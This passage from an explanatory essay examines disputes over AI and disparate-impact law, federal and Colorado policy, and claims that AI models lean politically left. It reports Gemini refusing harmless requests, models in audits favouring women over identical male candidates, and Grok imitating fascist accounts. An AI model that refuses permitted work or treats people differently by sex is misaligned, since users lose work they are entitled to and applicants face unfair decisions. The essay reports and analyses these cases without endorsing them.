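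AI could make that incentive stronger. Kim and Eisler expect a company to have trouble proving business necessity for a model that its own engineers can't explain. They welcome this as a reason to build models that people can interpret. Baker predicts that companies will respond by equalising the outputs. Barocas and Selbst, by contrast, expected the business necessity defence to succeed often. Who is right depends on whether courts accept evidence that a model predicts performance when the company can't explain why it does.

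A dispute over student loans shows how little the two sides may disagree. Upstart, a company that uses AI to approve loans and set interest rates, agreed to let a civil-rights law firm monitor its model. According to Bains, the firm found no proxies for race, but the model approved black applicants at lower rates, and the firm identified changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart adopted the firm's advice on testing but refused to change the model, because the changes would make it worse at predicting defaults and early repayment. The firm called the loss in accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and thought a court would require the changes.

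In the hiring example, this is like replacing ten people who each have a 70% chance of doing the job well with ten who each have a 68% chance. The employer should expect 6.8 good workers instead of 7. Baker would still object, because the original ten were slightly more likely to succeed. The monitor would reply that a difference this small does nothing for the business. The argument about quotas is largely about who decides how large a loss counts, and which way they lean when unsure.

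Many uses of AI don't involve a fixed number of places, such as the models Bains mentions that estimate the value of a house or a patient's risk of cancer. A more accurate estimate for one patient takes nothing from another, so the idea of a quota makes little sense here. Baker's list includes both kinds of use. A donated kidney can go to only one person, but a bank that approves one more mortgage doesn't have to refuse someone else.

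People on both sides also want better ways to detect discrimination. Kim and Eisler propose sending made-up applicant profiles to hiring and lending systems, requiring reports of outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to see aggregate results. VerBruggen wants the government to fund similar tests of employers. He cites an experiment in which Patrick Kline and two co-authors sent 83,000 fake applications to 108 large employers. About 25% of the applicants with white-sounding names heard back within 30 days, against 23% of those with black-sounding names. The same method could expose Baker's stealth quotas, since it can show whether a system scores identical applicants differently by group, whichever group it favors. Publishing group totals is riskier from Baker's point of view, because it would give companies one more reason to make the totals match.

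### Federal action and the Colorado lawsuit

President Trump adopted the quota argument as federal policy in April 2025. In an executive order, he said disparate impact forces employers into racial balancing, and he told agencies to stop using it as far as they could, give such cases low priority and start repealing their regulations on it. He also told the Attorney General to look for grounds to override state laws on it. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its rules for organisations that receive federal money, without first taking public comment.

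The order also called the doctrine unconstitutional. Hanania makes the same claim, which Bains traces to Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, published 12 years before Hanania's essay. Scalia had only raised the possibility. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further in two opinions in June 2026. According to Banks and colleagues, it concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact is unconstitutional, and on June 12 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against lending discrimination, creates no disparate-impact liability.

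A later administration can overrule both opinions, and neither repeals the 1991 Act. Even VerBruggen had called the constitutional argument "something of a stretch". States and private plaintiffs have also kept bringing cases. In July 2025 the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that its AI disadvantaged black and Hispanic borrowers, and to test its models for disparate impact.

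Colorado became the main test of whether a state could go further. Its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, college places and similar matters. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

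In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's Act violated equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. Allum Bokhari called the exemption a blatant double standard in *Democrats Weaponize AI Regulation to Push DEI* (The American Conservative, May 2026). He added that where places are limited, an algorithm built to favour one group must disfavour others.

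Bokhari overstates what the Act covered. He writes that algorithmic discrimination meant outputs that failed to mirror the state's preferred demographic ratios, but the Act's definition covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. That included deliberate discrimination and excluded disparities that the law permits. The Act's exemption was for expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. For an employer, that could mean advertising a job more widely, and Pauline Kim notes that courts have allowed efforts to diversify an applicant pool. Bokhari's complaint is much stronger for lending, because a lender's customers are the people who get the loans, so the exemption could have protected a lender that approved loans by race.

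Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on these arguments. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it also drops the bias audits and the diversity provision.

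The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets out what companies must do instead from January 1, 2027. They must tell people when an automated tool is materially influencing an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down is entitled to a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Existing discrimination law still applies, with fault divided between the company that built the tool and the company that used it. Applicants can use these rights whether they suspect prejudice or a quota. But a description of a tool's role need not reveal what its developers trained it to equalise, so the constraint Baker describes could stay hidden.

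The lawsuit is still pending, although the law it challenged has been replaced. In April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines and allowed xAI to seek an injunction within 28 days of the adoption of final rules under the old law or its replacement. The rules were still in draft on October 26, when *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for a delay of at least a year after their publication.

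Since Colorado has removed both provisions that the Justice Department challenged, a ruling on such provisions may have to come from a case in another state. Bokhari lists several candidates, including an Illinois law that makes it a civil-rights violation for an employer to use AI with a discriminatory effect, and California rules against automated hiring systems that produce a disparate impact.

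## Whether company culture makes AI models progressive

Baker thought companies would build quotas into their models because regulators and activists pushed them to. Other critics point to the culture of the companies and universities themselves. They say that the people who develop AI lean left, that conferences and training guidelines enforce this outlook, and that the models end up reflecting it.

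### Ethics review and "debiasing"

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, made this argument about universities. In 2020, NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, began requiring most authors to discuss their work's effects on society. The organisers said they might reject a paper, whatever its scientific quality, if its methods or data "create or reinforce unfair bias". Domingos calls this an ideological litmus test in *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (Quillette, 2021).

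Domingos treats the reaction to his complaint as further evidence. By his account, a research director at a large company posted a list of people who had followed him or liked his tweets. GeekWire reported that his old department publicly criticised his tone and his dismissal of worries about harm to marginalised groups. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said attention to ethics was "absolutely essential" but agreed with Domingos about the online attacks. Researchers who disagreed with the new norms evidently risked public abuse. It is harder to tell whether the norms changed the science, because Domingos doesn't name any paper that reviewers rejected for its politics.

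He makes a more technical claim in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*. He argues that learning algorithms are formulas with no knowledge of race or sex, so they can no more be prejudiced than the equation of a straight line, y = ax + b. In his view, "debiasing" them therefore means adding bias, for example by rejecting qualified credit card applicants so that equal numbers of men and women get a card.

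The statistician Andrew Gelman answered in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose managers rate disabled workers three points too low and a model computes 2x + 5. Those workers' scores will be six points too low, even though the formula doesn't include disability. Adding three points back to their ratings would remove that bias. Gelman grants that people rarely know how large the error is, and that trying to correct it can make things worse. Domingos writes as if all debiasing equalised selection rates, as it does in his credit-card example.

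### Gemini's images

The critics' best evidence about companies comes from Google. In early February 2024, it let users of its Gemini chatbot generate images of people. It suspended the feature about three weeks later, after Gemini had drawn popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images were inaccurate or even offensive.

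Google had deliberately tuned the system to show a range of people. Raghavan explained that someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

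The equal-selection-rates formula has the same weakness. An imaginary dog walker can be of any ethnicity, so varying it doesn't make the answer less accurate. But some depictions of a Viking are more accurate than others, and a rule that considers only the mix of people doesn't account for that.

Brian Chau, a software engineer and writer, thinks Google made the model "anti-white" on purpose. In From the New World's *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism*, he goes through the technical paper Google published with Gemini 1.5. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and ratings that shape how it answers. Chau attributes the ideology to fine-tuning. He calls a set of datasets about stereotypes the "smoking gun" and the likely direct cause of the images. He also found a reference to President Biden's executive order on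 AI and inferred that the government had contributed.

Chau doesn't show that Google trained the model on these datasets. In the passage he quotes, Google's researchers complain that models score close to 99% on most of them and that they need new ways to measure bias, so they were using the datasets as tests. Tests can still influence what developers aim for. Google has already conceded the most important part of his case, that its staff wanted diverse images and tuned the product to make them.

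### The federal order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, cites Gemini's images of popes and Vikings without naming the model. The order calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI". It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how groups appear in a model's outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

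The order applies only to the large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, which means that developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as the standing instructions it gives the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

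The Office of Management and Budget turned this into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies and set the guidance to expire after two years. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter of the same title in May to implement it.

The two principles can conflict with the order's definition of DEI. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question, and a model that must answer it truthfully will sometimes have to use the concept. The ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so whether it applies depends on how a model acquired its political leanings.

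### Rozado's three studies

The researcher David Rozado has done the most sustained measurement of AI models' political leanings on the critics' side, in reports for the Manhattan Institute, where Rufo also works. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), he gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires. It scored as left-leaning on 14 and moderate on one.

He also tested the filter OpenAI used to detect hateful text. He inserted 356 insulting adjectives into 19 sentence templates and changed only the group being insulted. The filter flagged insults to women more often than the same insults to men, and insults to Democrats more often than insults to Republicans. It gave little protection to the elderly, the poor or people with little schooling. He then fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer ones. The resulting model scored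 right of centre on tests that were not in its fine-tuning data. The computing cost less than $300.

Questionnaires force a model to pick an answer, which most users never do. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado therefore combined four methods, applied to 20 chat models and to six base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. He asked each model for 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and for comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. One method compared the wording with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party:

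score = distance from Democratic usage − distance from Republican usage

A negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. As a check, Rozado applied the measure to a million news articles and found it correlated at 0.80 with an outside rating of the outlets' politics. For two other methods, he used a smaller OpenAI model to classify the recommendations by whether they leaned left or right, and the comments on public figures by whether they were favourable. The fourth method used three political questionnaires, each given ten times.

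The chat models leaned left on average by every method. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least biased and xAI's Grok second, though both were still somewhat left of centre. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash ranked as the most biased. The base models leaned left only slightly, and they scored near the centre on the questionnaires. Rozado says a weakness of the wording test is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in ordinary English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

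*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) bears more directly on the argument about fairness. Rozado asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 situations, such as a promotion, a mortgage, a layoff or an eviction. He gave the models a document for each person and presented every pair twice, swapping the gender labels the second time. A model that ignored gender would pick the same document both times, and so choose one man and one woman.

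When being chosen was good for the person, the models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions and men in 43.6%, so the woman must have won both rounds in at least 13% of pairs. When Rozado deleted the gender field but left the names, the women's share fell only to 54.1%. When being chosen was bad, the models picked men 51.3% of the time, a negligible difference. In the ethnicity version, they chose white candidates very slightly less often for good outcomes, and the gap disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

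The preference for women is disparate treatment by the same logic that lets researchers use made-up applications to catch employers who discriminate. The order of the documents mattered slightly more than gender, with the models choosing the first candidate 57.2% of the time, and nobody attributes that to company politics. Ten of the 20 models wrote all the documents, so real applications might give different results. Knowledge at Wharton describes a separate audit that changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models in that audit rated both women and people of colour above white men.

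Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the models and auditing outcomes by group, because audits can reveal unequal treatment that hiding the labels has not removed. Padfield, by contrast, treats bias audits as a step towards racial preferences.

### Where the lean comes from

More recent tests have mostly replicated the finding about political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) ran eight models through 20 role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so widely that that average is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

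The test can produce part of the lean. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes that earlier measurements mostly rely on abstract tests designed for people. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voter questionnaire with their votes on actual Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, models agreed less with a party the further right it stood. On the referenda, they agreed most with two centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, both progressive and conservative ones. Some models also changed their answers with the language of the question, and Mistral's was consistent only half the time. Someone who asks a model about a particular law may therefore see much less of a lean than Rozado's questionnaires suggest.

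If some lean remains, the training text could explain part of it. Rozado notes that journalists and academics are mostly left of centre, and that Wikipedia has shown some left-leaning bias. But he thinks these sources are a small share of the training text, and he says the cause of the base models' mild lean is an open question. Fine-tuning looks like the larger cause, because chat models lean further than base models. This is uncertain, though, because base models often give rambling answers, which makes any lean harder to detect.

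Fine-tuning can happen without any political intentions. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines for training ChatGPT had a section on "culture war" topics, and according to Fortune (2023) they allowed the chatbot to argue for using more fossil fuels. When ChatGPT declined to write an admiring poem about Trump, Semafor was told that OpenAI had never made a rule or trained the model to avoid him.

John-Clark Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, suggests how a company could aim for neutrality and fail. Far-right writers online often use slurs and open threats in places where people also praise Trump and link to ordinary conservative websites. Far-left writers use such language less, and seldom while praising Joe Biden. Testers who teach a model to avoid hateful text may therefore teach it to avoid the mainstream conservative opinions that appear alongside it. Levin adds that most of the testers were Kenyan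 contractors earning as little as $1.32 an hour, who were unlikely to instill American gender theory.

His mechanism is plausible and would explain why the 2023 filter treated the two parties differently, but there is little direct evidence for it. Levin relies on ChatGPT's statement that it refused the poem because Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", and a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour may be just likely-sounding text. He himself warns against reading much into single quotations.

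Accuracy could also produce a political lean. On some questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the evidence favours one answer, and a model that gives that answer will contradict whichever side denies it. Accuracy can't explain why ChatGPT's answers opposed the death penalty in Rozado's 2023 tests, because facts alone don't settle whether the death penalty is right.

None of these explanations shows whether fairness research is sound. A chatbot's support for a higher minimum wage is no reason to doubt that calibration and equal error rates conflict. The critics have also borrowed the field's methods. Tel Aviv University's *New paper in Information, Communication & Society* summarises a study by Maayan Cohen and Eran Toch of widely shared posts from the launch of ChatGPT. They found that academics first spread a liberal critique about fairness and representation, and that conservative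 users of X then applied the same reasoning to the chatbot's treatment of conservatives, mostly Trump. Rozado's filter test works this way, changing only the group and comparing the results. If it is good evidence of unfairness to Republicans, the same test is good evidence of unfairness when the group is women or black applicants.

### Hanania on AI

Hanania entered this debate through Chau, who reproduced one of his examples in UnHerd in December 2022. Chau thought the example showed ChatGPT withholding politically inconvenient facts, and he blamed OpenAI's content filter. He looked up the filter's eight authors, found no overt partisans, and did not blame activist employees. He pointed instead to a paper with an OpenAI co-author that called "protected classes" in discrimination law a useful starting point for thinking about bias. He saw this paper as confirming Hanania's view that civil-rights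 law distorts what companies do.

The quotation does show researchers borrowing a legal category, but Rozado's test of the filter a month later fits the theory poorly. The filter did little for the elderly and favoured Democrats, although American employment law protects older workers and generally does not cover party membership in private firms.

In 2023 Hanania also wrote about whether AI might destroy humanity. He argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which would limit what even a very clever system could do. He then interviewed Robin Hanson and published an email exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, both sceptical of the danger. Hanania wrote that these conversations had shifted his views "quite a bit". He also wondered whether arguments over IQ had primed people to picture intelligence as a single scale running from animals to machines.

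Hanania (2026) returned to AI's politics in UnHerd in April, arguing that social media rewards whatever excites people, while AI companies sell accuracy and their models favour sources that elites consider credible. He thinks attempts to steer the models fail. Gemini produced images of black Nazis after Google told it to add diversity, and Grok began to imitate fascist accounts when Elon Musk tried to make it "anti-woke", so Musk stopped the experiment. Hanania compares the models to two intelligent people with the same information and an honest interest in the truth, who may disagree about politics but will not deny the result of the 2020 election. He expects customers would abandon a model that did, because they want one that works.

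Extreme steering went badly in both cases, but milder steering seems to work. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData, by July 11, 2025 xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok stands well apart from the other seven models. Rozado's $300 experiment also suggests that milder steering works, though he didn't check whether his model remained good at anything else. Gemini 1.5 was the most left-leaning family in his 2025 ranking without becoming useless. Hanania allows for "a more subtle Right-wing tilt" in Grok, so his claim is about how far a company can push a model before it stops working properly.

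Hanania's main evidence is a preprint by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), *@Grok Is This True?*. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests posted on X between February and September 2025 that asked Grok or a rival service, Perplexity, to check a claim. Users from both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both services more often rated Republican posts inaccurate. He finds it remarkable that Grok reached this result even though Musk had designed it to be anti-woke.

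This result does count against the idea that progressive staff explain every answer conservatives dislike. But users chose which posts to question, so it doesn't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general. Grok and Perplexity agreed with each other only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren 2026), a later version of the study, covers 1,555,275 requests and brings Grok almost level, at 57.9% against 59.3% on 188 posts.

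Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found multiple errors when it began routinely questioning Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in February 2026. Some models wrongly identified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel, and at least one identified a fake council poster as real. Posts about breaking news are a hard test, but they are also the ones people most want to check.

Two of the preprint's findings weaken the case for Hanania's optimism. His claim that Republicans rely more on AI holds only for Grok, since Perplexity's users were more often Democrats. This also suggests that politics affects which model people choose, which he doubts. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by either service made people's beliefs more accurate, but that Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok.

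Hanania agrees with the other critics about Gemini but disagrees with them about much else. Rozado, and Chau in 2022, saw the influence of universities and the established press on training data as a source of bias. Hanania sees the weight models give these sources as a reason to trust the models, particularly for a Republican base that he considers badly informed. If he is right, part of what the critics call a progressive lean is accuracy, and companies will lose customers over the rest even without a federal order.

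Hanania doesn't mention civil-rights law or algorithmic fairness in the UnHerd essay, and its argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier one. *The Origins of Woke* argues that companies adopt practices that do nothing for their customers because the law makes it risky not to, whereas the essay argues that companies give customers what they want. That may well be true of chatbots, whose users can see for themselves when one produces an image of a black Nazi and can switch to another product. It is less likely to hold for hiring models if, as Baker suspects, the employers who buy them care most about avoiding discrimination charges.
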